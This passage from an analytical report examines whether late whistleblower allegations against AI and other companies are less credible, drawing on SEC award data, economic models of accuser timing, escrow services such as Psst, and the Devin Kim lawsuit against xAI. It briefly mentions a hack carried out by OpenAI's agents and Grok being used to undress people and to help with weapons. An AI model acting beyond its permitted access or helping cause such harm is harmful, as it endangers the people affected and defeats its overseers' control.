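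The draft offers two explanations for why the people with the most to lose are not the quietest. The first is that they want to stop the fraud before it ruins the company. The second is that they may hope to sell their shares before the fraud becomes public. Half of the participants who held options in real life said that, on discovering a fraud, they would sell their shares if they had the chance, which could be illegal insider trading. At a private company like OpenAI in 2024, where staff could sell only at occasional tender offers, someone who wanted to sell before speaking out might have had to wait for months.

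### Are late reports less often true?

Answering this question directly requires data on how long each person waited to report and whether an investigation confirmed the claim. NAVEX collects both but publishes them separately. In 2025, investigators substantiated 44% of reports at the median organisation. The rate was 83% for imminent threats to people, animals or property, and 16% for retaliation.

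The category that people report fastest includes imminent threats, which are easier to confirm than retaliation. An investigator can inspect a blocked fire exit, but to confirm retaliation she has to establish why a manager gave somebody a bad review. This explains the difference between fast and slow reports just as well as the idea that fast reports are truer.

A comparison between regions offers slightly more direct evidence. According to figures on the legal news site Mondaq, the median gap between incident and report was 13 days in Europe, 12 in Asia-Pacific and 8 in North America, yet investigators substantiated between 45% and 48% of cases in every region. If late reports were much less reliable, Europe's rate would presumably have been noticeably lower.

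But an average for a whole region can hide a large difference between individual reports. Suppose, with invented figures, that investigators confirm 53% of prompt reports and only 33% of late ones, and that 40% of European reports are late, compared with 25% of North American ones. The overall rates are then:

Europe: 0.60 × 53% + 0.40 × 33% = 45%

North America: 0.75 × 53% + 0.25 × 33% = 48%

Late reports in this example fare far worse than prompt ones, yet both results fall within the range that the regions reported. The regional figures are equally compatible with no difference between late and prompt reports.

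A report that nobody can confirm may still be true. Memories fade, as NAVEX notes, and companies delete old messages. Late reports could be substantiated less often because the evidence has disappeared by the time anyone looks for it.

#### What the SEC's reduced awards can tell us

The SEC reduced about 20% of the whistleblower awards it issued through 2015 because of unreasonable delay, according to National Law Review's *When is Best Time to Report Fraud or Misconduct to SEC?* (2017), an article by a law firm that represents whistleblowers. The SEC pays only for information that leads to successful enforcement, according to its *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), so even these late reports had helped it win cases.

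Some of these tips were very good. Scheetz and Wall note that the two largest awards up to 2018, $83 million shared by three people and $30 million to one, would both have been larger without the delay. In March 2022 the SEC awarded a whistleblower $1.25 million, an amount it had reduced for lateness, while praising the "specific and credible information" that had prompted staff to open the investigation (National Law Review's *SEC Awards Whistleblower $1.25 Million, Lowers Award Due to Unreasonable Delay* (2022) quotes the order).

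Orrick's *SEC awards whistleblower $1.5 million after reducing amount for reporting delay* (2018) describes a whistleblower who was partly to blame for the misconduct, waited more than a year to report it, and came forward only after learning that the SEC was investigating. The whistleblower's motives look poor, but the information still contributed to a successful case.

The SEC cuts these awards because investors go on losing money while an insider stays silent, not because it considers late information unreliable. In one case that Scheetz and Wall quote from the SEC's 2016 report, most of the money the company had to give back came from misconduct that took place after the whistleblower knew about it. A late whistleblower can deserve to be criticized for the delay and still deserve to be believed about the facts.

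None of this shows how often late tips are wrong, because the SEC gives no awards for wrong tips. Half of the likelihood ratio, the share of false tips that are late, is therefore missing. The table uses an assumed share of 20% for true tips and three invented shares for false ones.

| Share of false tips that are late | Likelihood ratio of lateness | An undecided observer's new odds that a late tip is true |
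|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 | 2 to 1 |
| 20% | 1 | 1 to 1 |
| 40% | 0.5 | 1 to 2 |

The awards are compatible with all three rows. Lateness could count for a tip, against it or not at all.

The 20% figure is also an unreliable estimate of the share of true tips that come late. By 2017 the SEC had received more than 22,000 tips and rewarded only 46 people, so the reductions through 2015 probably involved fewer than ten people. The SEC counts only delays it considers unreasonable, which leaves out people who waited a long time for a good reason. It is also less likely to pursue old misconduct, so some late but accurate tips could not earn an award. Many of the thousands of people who got nothing may have reported something true that was too small, too old or already known.

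The awards therefore show that a person who waited is not necessarily lying, but they don't show that waiting makes no difference to how likely a person is to be right.

### How much of this applies to AI companies?

The finding that whistleblowers tend to try their employer first is probably the one that carries over best to AI companies. It holds for drug companies, government contractors and employees in general, and four of the six named insiders in AIWI's case studies did so too. AI companies also employ people whose job is to raise safety problems internally, so many complaints will begin as ordinary work, with no clear reporting date.

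The figures on how long people wait to report apply to some AI allegations but not others. A missing safety test resembles an accounting problem, since the employee has to check records before she can be sure. Harassment reports are a poor guide to such cases because the person reporting is often the victim and knows at once what happened. An employee who finds that her company skipped a test has usually suffered no injury herself, and she may be less angry and slower to act.

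Rewards should matter less to AI employees. An employee could earn an SEC award by showing that her company misled investors about safety, but not by warning that the industry is moving too fast. Former AI staff therefore probably didn't delay most of their public warnings in the hope of an SEC award, though that hope might explain a late allegation of fraud.

The findings on whether late reports are true are the hardest to apply to AI companies. Investigators can substantiate a claim that somebody falsified an invoice. But much of what worries AI researchers is legal, and the harm they fear has not happened yet, so no investigation can confirm it and no regulator will win a case over it. A study of whether late warnings are less often right would take years, and even then the absence of a disaster would not prove a warning wrong, because the company might have heeded it.

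Someone who wants to confirm a suspicion of fraud can spend three months studying the ledgers and learn more, but a researcher who fears how a future model will behave cannot check until somebody builds it. She can speak without confirmation and be criticized for offering no proof, or wait for an incident that makes the danger easier to believe. Jacob Coxon gave the hack by OpenAI's agents as the reason for his timing. An incident is often the closest thing to evidence that someone with this kind of concern will get, though observers may suspect opportunism when a warning soon follows one.

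## Why wait for someone else to speak first?

Some insiders wait for a colleague to speak first. *New Tools to Reduce the Risks for Whistleblowers*, an article from the Global Investigative Journalism Network, reports that former Uber executive Mark MacGann held back evidence of wrongdoing at the company for many months while he waited for other worried colleagues to step forward.

The first person to accuse a powerful employer faces the retaliation alone, and the employer can dismiss her as a liar or a crank. *Information Escrows* (Ayres and Unkovic, 2012) calls this the "first-mover disadvantage". A second accuser makes both more credible and harder to punish, so everyone would prefer to go second, and if everyone waits, nobody speaks. Economists compare this to hungry penguins at the edge of an ice floe, each unwilling to dive first in case a killer whale is waiting.

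Ayres and Unkovic add that people are often unsure whether what they experienced was wrong. Their example is a student who can't decide whether a professor's lingering hug was inappropriate and feels surer once another student objects to the same thing. The hypothetical Ruth might wonder whether the missing safety test mattered until a second engineer complained about it.

The False Claims Act gives people a financial reason to go first, because only the first person to bring a claim can earn the reward. But someone who publicly criticises an AI company isn't competing for a reward, so she usually has nothing to offset the risks of going first.

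### A model of honest and dishonest accusers

False accusers would also prefer that others accuse the same person. In *Credibility of Crime Allegations*, the economists Lee and Suen (2020) built a mathematical model to find out whether false accusers wait longer than truthful ones. Lee and Suen had sexual misconduct in mind, where there is often no physical evidence and the same offender may harm several people.

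1. **The accused** is either guilty or innocent, and observers cannot tell which. Over two periods, a guilty person may harm one victim in each. An innocent person may offend somebody in each who is willing to lie about him.
2. **An accuser** can report publicly at once. If she came first, she can also wait until the end of the second period to see whether anybody else speaks. When she has seen no earlier report, she does not know whether she is the first person with an accusation or whether somebody before her kept quiet.
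3. **Costs and benefits** are the same for true and false accusers. Both want the accused arrested, which is worth 1 to them. Each has a private cost of speaking, somewhere between 0 and 1.
4. **The authorities** act only if two people report. Other outcomes are possible, but Lee and Suen concentrate on this one.
5. **The only difference** is that a true accuser thinks it more likely that another accuser exists. Offenders tend to repeat their crimes, whereas someone who invents a charge has no particular reason to expect a second person to make one.

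The only hard decision is whether to report first. Once someone else has reported, a second report secures the arrest, which is worth at least as much as what a person loses by speaking, so everyone who can add a report does, honest or not. If nobody else has reported by the end, a lone report would achieve nothing, so anyone still silent stays silent.

Someone who speaks first loses the same amount whether or not another accuser exists. If there is another, speaking first guarantees that she will join in. Waiting avoids the loss when there is nobody else, but it risks leaving two people silent, each waiting for the other. People who would lose little by speaking therefore do so at once, and those who would lose more speak only after someone else has.

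Lee and Suen found that true accusers are more willing than false ones to speak first, even though they have more reason to think that somebody else will. Going first is useful only if there is another accuser to encourage, and true accusers think that more likely, so they will accept more hardship to do it. False accusers more often wait until a first report makes success certain. Observers who understand this will give less weight to a report that comes only after someone else's.

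If accusers care as much about later costs and benefits as about immediate ones, the result is a short equation:

a = p × (1 − a + a²)

Here p is the chance an accuser gives to another accuser existing, and a is the share of such accusers who speak at once. In Lee and Suen's example, p is 60% for true accusers and 20% for false ones. About 45% of true accusers and 17% of false ones then speak at once. (Their article prints 41% for the true accusers, but their equation gives 45%, so the figures below differ slightly from theirs.)

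A hypothetical example has 10,000 guilty people and 10,000 innocent ones, with a 20% chance in each period that somebody has an accusation to make. Among them, 1,200 guilty people and 400 innocent ones have two potential accusers.

| What the two accusers do | Guilty | Innocent | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both report promptly | 542 | 69 | 7.9 |
| One reports promptly, and the other then reports late | 297 | 57 | 5.2 |
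| Both stay silent | 361 | 274 | 1.3 |

The pair with a late report is less convincing than the prompt pair, but it is still strong evidence. A single prompt report, before anyone has had time to follow it, has a likelihood ratio of only about 2, so the late report makes guilt considerably more likely than it looked before. This example doesn't support dismissing a late second accuser as an opportunist whose report adds nothing to the first accuser's claim.

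There are exceptions in which a late second report slightly weakens the case. If true accusers put the chance of another accuser at 90% and false ones at 80%, about 72% of the true ones and 61% of the false ones speak immediately. A second accuser is then almost as likely to exist for an innocent person as for a guilty one, so her existence proves little, but false accusers are still more likely to wait.

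The pattern also depends on the authorities needing two reports. If one is enough, nobody needs the encouragement of an earlier report, and an accuser who expects that others exist can leave the reporting to them. True accusers have more reason to expect others, so they wait more often. With the same 60% and 20%, only 40% of true accusers would speak at once, compared with 80% of false ones. Lee and Suen set this case aside because police would have to arrest people on implausibly weak evidence. It is harder to set aside for public criticism of a company, since a single widely read post can do damage without any authority acting on it.

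### Does the model fit AI companies?

The model fits best when a company does the same thing to many people. OpenAI routinely gave departing staff its restrictive exit agreement, so anyone who received one could guess that others had too. Someone who made up such an agreement could not have expected a stranger to confirm it. In such cases, willingness to speak first and invite others to follow is a good sign that the account is true.

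Lee and Suen acknowledge that their model leaves out settlements and the confidentiality clauses that usually come with them. That omission matters for OpenAI's former staff, who had a contractual reason to stay silent no matter how many other accusers they expected.

The fit is much worse for a single safety decision that few people saw. Perhaps only three people know about Ruth's missing test, and the other two may have approved the decision to skip it. Suppose a true accuser in her position sees a 10% chance that somebody else will back her up, and a false accuser sees a 5% chance. By the same equation, 91% of true accusers and 95% of false ones would wait, so waiting would be almost worthless as evidence.

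A company may also limit how many people can confirm an allegation. Lee and Suen discuss a rival model by the economists Harry Pei and Bruno Strulovici, in which an offender keeps the number of victims low to avoid facing several accusers. A true victim then has less reason than a false accuser to expect support, the reverse of what Lee and Suen assume. Letting only a few people see test results could have a similar effect, whether the company does so to hide problems or to protect trade secrets.

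Lee and Suen note that reporting workplace harassment can be much less risky once the accuser has left the firm, because the employer has fewer ways to retaliate. This gives an honest employee a good reason to wait until she leaves, even if she is sure of her facts and expects others to support her. A dishonest employee has the same reason to wait, so observers can learn little about an accuser's honesty from her silence before she left.

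Another reason to be careful with Lee and Suen's conclusion is that their model assumes accusers know whether the accused is guilty. Honest accusers may be unsure, as Ayres and Unkovic describe, while a person who makes up a story knows it is false. If many honest employees stay quiet until a colleague's complaint convinces them that they saw something wrong, late reports will be true more often than Lee and Suen's reasoning implies.

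The model also explains little about warnings. A second researcher who fears the same future danger adds an opinion, perhaps a well-informed one, but does not confirm that anything happened. She can still make it easier for the first to speak. The thirteen people who signed the open letter of June 2024 spoke together, so none of them had to go first.

### Sealing reports until they match

Ayres and Unkovic proposed information escrows, which let people report without going first. An escrow service holds a report and releases it only when a set condition is met, usually a matching second report. A person describes what happened and names the accused. The authorities see her report only if someone else names the same person, and they then receive both reports at once, so neither accuser has to come forward alone.

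They simulated how this might work at a university where some professors harass between one and four students. After informally asking professors and students what victims would do, they assumed that 10% would complain openly without waiting, and that 20% of the rest would complain after someone else had. With an escrow available, a harasser's chance of facing an investigation rose from 27.3% to 31.2%. For a professor who had harassed four students, it rose from 34.4% to 40.7%. For one who had harassed a single student, it fell from 10% to 9.5%, because some lone victims who would have complained openly used the escrow instead, and their reports were never matched.

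The inputs were guesses, so the sizes of these effects mean little. But the drop for professors with one victim follows from the design, and it matters for AI companies. If Ruth is the only person willing to report the missing test, an escrow could hold her report forever. This is why Ayres and Unkovic wanted users to remain free to complain directly.

Callisto, a system for reporting sexual assault that eight American universities had adopted by late 2017, works much like their proposal. A student can record an accusation that the school will receive only if another student names the same person.

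Lee and Suen object that two sealed reports are less credible than two open ones. Accusers risk almost nothing by depositing a report until another report matches it, so true and false accusers would all deposit immediately. In the example above, all 1,200 pairs who accuse a guilty person and all 400 who accuse an innocent one would produce a match. The likelihood ratio would be 3, lower than for either kind of open pair. The escrow would catch 361 more guilty people, but also 274 more innocent ones.

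"Once you seal an allegation, you kill the encouragement effect," Lee told the American Economic Association's *Breaking the silence* (2020). Someone who goes first in public shows that she expects others to follow, which she can't do with a sealed report. An escrow for sealed reports could even backfire. If a school required a likelihood ratio of 4 before acting, two open reports would be enough but two sealed ones would not, so victims would have no reason to use the escrow.

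Ayres and Unkovic make a good counterargument. A person who deposits a sealed report has not seen the earlier one, so she cannot have copied it unless the two accusers colluded. If both reports describe the same unusual behaviour, the resemblance is strong evidence. Lee and Suen's model can't account for this because its reports contain only the accusation.

Their objection is therefore convincing for bare accusations but much weaker for detailed ones. Suppose two engineers who have never discussed the matter each deposit a report that their employer skipped the same test on the same model in the same week. Their matching reports deserve more trust than an open report followed by a second person's "me too", even a sincere one.

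### Psst, an escrow for technology workers

The nonprofit Psst offers people in technology companies and government a similar service. Its co-founder Jennifer Gibson told GIJN that the service was loosely modelled on Callisto. An employee can deposit a document or a concern in an encrypted online safe, even if she has only a small piece of the story. She can ask to speak to a lawyer immediately, or only if somebody else deposits something related.

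Psst leaves the company's name and the area of work unencrypted so that its legal team can look for matches. If the depositors have asked to be told about matches, the lawyers open the matching entries and contact each person separately. Neither learns who the other is unless both agree. In August 2025, Psst's staff still matched entries by hand but planned to automate the process, according to Semafor's *Nonprofit connects tech whistleblowers to improve AI oversight*.

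After a match at Psst, the lawyers check the story and gather documents, and the depositors then decide whether to approach a regulator, a member of Congress or a journalist, or to drop the matter. The lawyers' check weakens Lee and Suen's objection further, because a false accuser would have to get past a lawyer's questions as well as find a match. But Psst still has to establish that depositors work where they say they do. Its funding page on Manifund listed authentication and spam among the problems Psst hoped to solve in the next version of the safe.

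Few people had used the matching service when GIJN described it. In its first year Psst received about 100 requests for support, and 55 employees made deposits in the test version of the safe. Gibson knew of at least one match. Most people wanted to speak to a lawyer right away, and the vast majority wanted to remain anonymous.

One match is too few to show whether the idea works. The deposits come from many employers, so two will rarely concern the same problem until there are many more deposits. The preference for a lawyer also suggests that many of these people needed advice on their own position more urgently than they needed a second accuser.

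Psst has had more visible results from helping people directly. Its first clients included a group of former Microsoft employees who disclosed that the company was selling AI to oil firms while promoting the technology as a way to cut carbon emissions. Gibson told Time that Microsoft could not immediately tell which of them had supplied the information, so it could not go after any one person. Psst also supported Attaullah Baig, WhatsApp's former head of security, who went public in September 2025, alleging that Meta had failed to protect users' data. He used his own name and sued the company.

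Gibson thinks technology companies responded to earlier leaks by restricting access to information and watching their staff more closely. As a result, she said, the people who come to Psst have "fewer and fewer big pieces of the puzzle". An employee who knows only part of what happened may need a colleague's information before they can make an allegation at all, which is a more basic reason to wait than fear of going first.

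### Journalists wait too

Reporters often serve as an escrow for allegations. Lee and Suen give the example of *The New York Times*, which published its first story about the film producer Harvey Weinstein in October 2017 after gathering allegations from several women. None of them faced the consequences of accusing him publicly until the newspaper also had the others' accounts.

A reporter might look for a second source because the first could be mistaken or lying, and because the newspaper may have to defend the story in court. A second source also protects the first, because the company can no longer be sure who talked. Ayres and Unkovic suggested that sources could deposit information that a newspaper would receive only once others had confirmed it.

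Documents can replace a second witness, but checking them takes time. MacGann met a *Guardian* reporter in Geneva in January 2022 with two suitcases of phones, hard drives and papers. He supplied more than 100,000 records, and the resulting series, the Uber Files, appeared in July. A reader who knew only the publication date would have thought he decided to speak about six months later than he did.

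MacGann was also unusually helpful. Sandrine Rigaud, a former editor of the investigative group Forbidden Stories, told GIJN that few sources are ready to help reporters understand and verify what they have leaked. She added that AI makes it easier to forge convincing documents that supposedly come from hackers, so reporters have to check more before they publish.

The publication date of a story with many sources mostly shows when the reporters had enough to print. *The Washington Post*'s February 2026 article on xAI, for example, drew on more than half a dozen former employees, and the first of them could have contacted the newspaper months before the last.

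The same is true of a recent story about Proton, a company known for its encrypted email service. In *Manifestos, Fear, and 'Loser Thinking'*, published on 29 October 2026, Cox (2026) reported that Proton's chief executive was pushing engineers to build with AI even when they had security concerns. According to Bot Mutiny's *Proton CEO Told Staff to Use AI More* (2026), the story relied on eight current employees, one former employee, and internal messages and recordings. In one of those messages, from the end of August, the chief executive dismissed as "loser thinking" an employee's request for a few days to test new code for security flaws.

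The article appeared two months after that message. Two days before it appeared, Bot Mutiny had covered an earlier report that Proton would re-interview some staff about their use of AI, in a review that might cost them their jobs. A suspicious reader could conclude that the employees spoke up to protect themselves. But they may have contacted the reporter in September, before they knew of any review, and he may have spent the following weeks finding the other sources and listening to the recordings.

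## Is a claim made just before a deadline less credible?

False accusers in Lee and Suen's model wait for somebody else to speak first. A person with a weak claim may also wait until just before an election, a vote or a share listing, so that nobody has time to check it. *When to Drop a Bombshell* (Gratton, Holden and Kolotilin, 2018) models this second kind of delay mathematically and tests the model on American political scandals and share listings.

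### How the model works

1. **The claim** is either sound or unsound, which here means that further checking would tend to support it or to undermine it. The person who could make it, whom the economists call the sender, knows which. The audience does not.
2. **The material** the sender needs in order to go public arrives at a random time. The audience cannot see whether it has arrived.
3. **The sender** can release it at once, hold it for a while or never use it.
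4. **The audience** begins to learn only after the release, and an earlier release gives it more to go on by the deadline.
5. **The deadline** is fixed. The sender wants the audience to believe the claim as strongly as possible on that day, and cares about nothing afterwards.

In an election, the sender might be an opposition party with damaging material about the president. Every sender benefits from being trusted, but scrutiny helps only those whose claims are sound.

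In the stable outcome, the share of unsound claims rises as the deadline approaches, and the audience trusts early claims more. For a dishonest sender, the extra trust gained by speaking early exactly offsets the extra risk of exposure. If only sound claims came out early, the audience would fully believe every early claim, and people with unsound claims would hurry to release theirs too. If sound and unsound claims came out on the same schedule, early claims would earn no extra trust, so people with unsound claims would hold them back to avoid scrutiny.

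In Gratton and colleagues' model, honest senders release their material as soon as they have it. Some get it only in the last few days, so the audience cannot dismiss every late claim as false. The equations also allow outcomes in which everybody avoids certain dates for fear of what the audience would think, but Gratton and colleagues exclude these with a standard rule for such models.

### An example with a hundred days

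In one version of the model, checking can debunk an unsound claim but cannot prove a sound one. Gratton and colleagues plot an example, which the table below rescales to 100 days. The audience starts undecided. Material takes an average of 100 days to arrive, and an unsound claim lasts an average of 50 days before somebody debunks it.

| Day of release | Audience's belief on release | Chance that an unsound claim survives to day 100 | Belief on day 100 if nobody has debunked it |
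|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 81% | 37% | 92% |
| 60 | 58% | 45% | 75% |
| 75 | 43% | 61% | 56% |
| 90 | 37% | 82% | 41% |

Nobody releases an unsound claim before about day 46, so the audience fully believes anything that comes out earlier.

A dishonest sender who speaks on day 60 has a 45% chance of reaching the deadline undetected, and the audience will then give the claim a 75% chance of being true. Multiplying the two gives about 34%. The other rows also give about 34%, and an audience that hears nothing ends up at the same figure. A dishonest sender therefore does equally well by speaking on any day after day 46 or by staying silent. An honest sender's claim can't be debunked, so it gets the full credibility shown in the last column, and the sender does best by speaking early.

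Most dishonest senders in this example never make a claim. By the deadline, 63% of sound claims have come out but only 28% of unsound ones, although the material was equally likely to arrive for both. An observer who knows that a claim was made, but not when, should therefore think it about 69% likely to be sound.

Timing matters much less when a claim is slow to check. If debunking an unsound claim took 1,000 days on average instead of 50, the audience's belief in a claim on its release would fall only from 52% if it came out on the first day to 49% on the last. Releasing a false claim late protects it only if people would otherwise have exposed it in time. The date is therefore weak evidence about a claim that outsiders can't check quickly. It is even weaker evidence about a warning about future AI systems, such as the one Jacob Coxon published while Anthropic's share listing was pending,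 since a few more months would not have shown whether he was right.

### Do unsound claims really come out later?

The first test used political scientist Brendan Nyhan's data on when *The Washington Post* first mentioned each scandal involving a sitting president between 1977 and 2008. Gratton and colleagues kept the 15 scandals from the first terms of the five presidents in that period, all of whom ran for re-election. They classified each scandal using later news reports, court decisions and scholarly books. They coded it as real if evidence eventually confirmed wrongdoing or other damaging conduct by the president, close family or political associates, and as fake if somebody won a libel case over it or investigators cleared everyone involved.

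Most of the fake scandals broke in the three months before the election, while the real ones were spread across the four years. In UNSW's *Vital Signs*, Holden cites two of the fakes, the October 1980 claim that Jimmy Carter's brother was a Libyan agent of influence and the 1996 claim that Bill Clinton's White House had improperly obtained FBI files on its opponents.

With so few scandals, the pattern could be luck. If real and fake scandals had the same timing, a difference at least this strong would turn up about 11% of the time (p = 0.114). For scandals in the last 60 weeks before each election, the figure drops to 0.3%, but there are only ten of them, and Gratton and colleagues chose the 60-week cut-off themselves. Classifying the scandals as real or fake also took judgement. One affair fitted neither category, and someone investigators cleared may still have done what the newspapers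 said.

Nyhan had also found that fewer scandals appear when the news is crowded. This does not help to test the model, because the model could explain either fewer scandals or more. Busy reporters uncover fewer scandals, but they also check less, which makes it safer to release a fake one.

The second test has far more data. Gratton and colleagues measured the gap between the announcement of an IPO and the first day of trading for US firms that listed from 1983 to 2016. They called a firm good if its shares beat the market over the following years and bad if they did not. A firm that expects to disappoint should prefer a short gap, because investors then have less time to study its prospectus, and bad firms did tend to have shorter gaps.

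| Period over which they judged the shares | Firms | p-value for "good and bad firms have the same gaps" | p-value for "the share of good firms rises steadily with the gap" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 529 | 0.001 | Below 0.001 |
| 5 years | 403 | Below 0.001 | 0.361 |

A low p-value is evidence against the statement at the top of its column. The data for both sets of firms rule out identical gaps, but only the five-year data are compatible with the steady rise in the last column, which the model predicts. Gratton and colleagues also acknowledge that they cannot show that bad firms hurried to avoid scrutiny. A firm running out of money may need to list quickly and then perform badly, even if nobody planned to hide anything.

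The IPO test concerns what firms disclose about themselves. It is reasonable evidence that companies with poor prospects give investors less time to examine them, but not evidence about people who accuse a company before it lists, because a former employee does not set the listing date and usually does not sell the shares. Scandals are more like a whistleblower's allegation, but the test that uses them is the weaker of the two.

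### When a contract makes people wait

The model does not account for an exit agreement that stops an honest person from speaking as soon as she has something to say. An illustration with invented numbers shows how much that matters, holding everyone's behaviour fixed apart from the delay the contract causes.

Suppose that half of all potential claims are sound. Of the sound ones, people make 40% early and 40% late, and never make the other 20%. Of the unsound ones, they make 15% early and 45% late, and never make 40%. The probability that an early claim is sound is then

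0.40 ÷ (0.40 + 0.15) = 0.73

and the probability for a late one is 0.40 ÷ (0.40 + 0.45) = 0.47. Now add a gag, a contract that moves some early claims to the late period.

| Situation | Early claim is sound | Late claim is sound |
|---|---|---|
| No gag | 0.73 | 0.47 |
| Gag delays half of the early sound claims | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Gag delays half of the early claims of both kinds | 0.73 | 0.53 |

If the gag delays only sound claims, the date is no longer evidence of whether a claim is sound. If it delays sound and unsound claims equally, an early claim is still more credible than a late one, but a late claim now slightly raises an undecided observer's belief instead of lowering it.

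Real contracts probably fall between the two. A non-disparagement clause should delay both true and false claims. A confidentiality agreement restricts true claims more than false ones, because a person who invents an internal test reveals no secret.

An observer can make this adjustment only if she knows about the gag. Before May 2024, few outsiders knew what OpenAI asked departing employees to sign, so anyone who applied the first row of the table to its former staff would have trusted late critics too little. The adjustment also depends on when the gag ended. If a company releases someone from her contract and she waits another two years to speak, the contract explains only her silence before the release.

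Once observers start to forgive lateness, someone with an unsound claim has more reason to wait and then blame a contract. A late speaker's case is therefore stronger if she can show the agreement, or if other former employees confirm that they received the same one.

A late claim is less convincing than an early one, but in this example it lowers an undecided observer's belief only from 0.50 to 0.47, even without a gag. If she had been listening for a claim all along, the early silence would already have lowered her belief to 0.41, so the late claim would raise it. Gratton and colleagues prove that in their model a release always makes the audience more confident than it was just before, however near the deadline, so a late claim is still better than none.

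### Honest reasons to speak just before a deadline

People pay most attention to a candidate just before an election and to a company just before its shares go on sale. An honest critic wants that attention as much as a dishonest one does. The honest critic may also think that investors deserve to know before they buy, or that the company is most likely to change its behavior while it has something to lose.

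Gratton and colleagues argue that public attention alone doesn't explain late releases. If it did, real and fake scandals would both cluster before elections, but in their data only the fake ones did. The reasoning is good, but it rests on the same 15 scandals. It also leaves open the possibility that everyone prefers to release scandals when the public is paying attention, and that dishonest people have a further reason to wait.

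Leverage is harder to fit into the model because the model's sender wants only to be believed. A person suing a company may want a settlement, and the company will probably pay more to settle in the week before a listing than in an ordinary week. Both honest and dishonest plaintiffs therefore have a reason to time their claims this way. A dishonest plaintiff may benefit more, since she would rather settle than go to trial, but the company may also know that her case is weak and refuse to settle.

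Sometimes a claim comes out just before a deadline because the material arrived late. A month before the 2016 election, *The Washington Post* published an 11-year-old recording of Donald Trump talking crudely about women. The newspaper said it had obtained the unedited video only a few hours earlier. When the FBI's director, James Comey, reopened the inquiry into Hillary Clinton's emails 11 days before the same election, he wrote that his staff had briefed him on the new material the day before. His critics believed the FBI had had it for weeks. Both arguments were rightly about when the material arrived, because a claim published soon after someone learns of it is no less credible for coming just before a vote.

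A model by Guttman, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2014), in *Not Only What but Also When*, supports the opposite view. In it, a manager may learn several pieces of information about his firm over time and wants a high share price in each of two periods. Investors interpret a later disclosure more favourably than an earlier one, even though the date on which the manager learns something is unrelated to the firm's value.

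The two results are compatible. In Guttman and colleagues' model, as Gratton and colleagues explain, investors can verify a disclosure instantly and with certainty, so nobody gains by shortening the time for scrutiny. Like the IPO test, the model concerns what a firm reveals about itself, so it gives no reason to trust late accusers more than early ones. But it does show that the rule "later means less credible" holds only when the audience needs time to check. If a former employee publishes a test log that anyone can authenticate within the hour, she gains very little by publishing it the day before a listing.

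Holden considered how quickly a claim could be checked when he judged a real disclosure. On 27 September 2020, 37 days before the presidential election, *The New York Times* reported that Donald Trump had paid $750 in federal income tax in the year he won the presidency. Holden assumed that the timing was deliberate but still found the story credible, because there was time for a good deal of scrutiny and other people could probably prove or disprove such a claim quickly.

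### Devin Kim and the SpaceX listing

Devin Kim sued xAI and its parent company, SpaceX, on 9 June 2026, three days before SpaceX planned to sell shares to the public. According to Daily Journal's *Former xAI engineer alleges retaliation over AI safety warnings* (2026), people expected the sale to raise about $75 billion, more than any before it. Kim, whose leaving date was missing from the earlier table of cases, says that xAI fired him in September 2025, so he went public about nine months after leaving, the longest known wait in that table.

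Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026) reported the allegations of Kim, an engineer who joined xAI in 2024 and rose to a leadership position within months. Kim says he complained repeatedly that the company's neglect of safety "virtually guaranteed that the Company would commit unlawful acts", from discrimination to the spread of weapons of mass destruction. He says Musk expected proper safety testing, but Kim's supervisor, the co-founder Jimmy Ba, disregarded this and rejected the safeguards Kim proposed. According to Kim, Ba fired him just before he was due to present to the company's leaders on AI safety. Kim is seeking unspecified damages for retaliation and wrongful discharge. xAI and SpaceX did not immediately respond to requests for comment.

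Kim released his material three days before a deadline. He had not just obtained it, since he had known about his own dismissal for nine months. On its face, this is the pattern that Gratton and colleagues associate with unsound claims, but their model fits his case badly in two ways.

First, a lawsuit does not end when the shares start trading. A sender in the model cares only about what people believe on the day of the deadline. Kim's lawsuit allows xAI to demand his documents, question him under oath and bring its own witnesses after the listing. If his story is false, filing in June did not spare him that scrutiny, unless he expected the company to settle quickly.

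The other is how quickly outsiders can check the claim. They could not have inspected xAI's internal messages any more easily in March 2026 than in June. Reporters would have had more time to find former colleagues, which would have helped somewhat, but the most useful evidence would have stayed inside the company until a court ordered its release. The slow version of the 100-day example, where belief falls only from 52% to 49%, is probably a better guide to this lawsuit than the fast one.

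Devin Kim's new job could also explain the date of the suit. On 2 June, a week before he sued, the Center for AI Safety's *CAIS Names Former xAI Leader Devin Kim President* (2026) announced his job at the nonprofit. The announcement described his work on Grok but did not mention that xAI had fired him. People looking for work have good reason not to sue their last employer until they have found a job. The job may also have given Kim a new interest in publicity about AI risk, so it does not settle his motive.

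Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026) noted that the suit also came months after a global uproar over people using Grok to digitally undress others. Kim or his lawyers may have thought a court would take his complaints more seriously than it would have in the autumn. On the day of the suit, a Canadian watchdog reported that Grok had broken the country's privacy laws, according to Developments Today's *A whistleblower-style case is putting internal AI safety culture under a spotlight*. A critic could call that timing suspicious as well, though Kim could have planned it only if he knew the watchdog's publication date in advance.

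A legal filing deadline is a less likely explanation, because California's one-year limit for complaints to its Labor Commissioner would have run until September 2026. The simplest explanation may be that Kim and his lawyers wanted the attention and bargaining power that the listing gave them. Even if so, that motive would be weak evidence of whether Ba fired Kim for raising safety concerns.

Records could be much stronger evidence than timing. If Kim was about to give a safety presentation, there should be a calendar invitation, draft slides or colleagues who expected to attend. Suppose an invitation is five times as likely to exist if his account is true as if it is false. Seeing one would raise an observer's confidence in his claim to 82% if they had lowered it to 47% because the claim came late, and to 83% if they had ignored the date and stayed at 50%.

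Kim repeated his allegations in October at a New York City Council hearing on AI safety. CBS News' *Elon Musk's SpaceX testifies at NYC Council meeting on AI safety* reported that SpaceX had missed an earlier hearing and sent a witness to this one only after the council subpoenaed it. Kim told the council that only three of the company's 200 technical employees had worked on AI safety training while he worked there, according to BKReader's *NYC Council Holds Follow-Up AI Safety Hearing on SpaceXAI*. *xAI Safety* (Kang, 2026) reported that Kim said he had warned that Grok could help people make bombs and biological weapons, and that his boss had replied that safety work was useless because AI would kill everyone anyway. Kim also said the company had pressed him to bypass safety features.

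The company's witness, Gabriela Castillo Madrid, a senior manager of government affairs, testified under oath that she did not know about Kim's dismissal or his allegations. Council Speaker Julie Menin told reporters afterwards that she believed the witness was lying. It would be surprising if nobody had briefed Castillo Madrid on a lawsuit that the press had covered for four months. But her answer neither confirms nor denies Kim's claims, and what a government affairs manager knew is poor evidence of why an engineer lost his job a year earlier.

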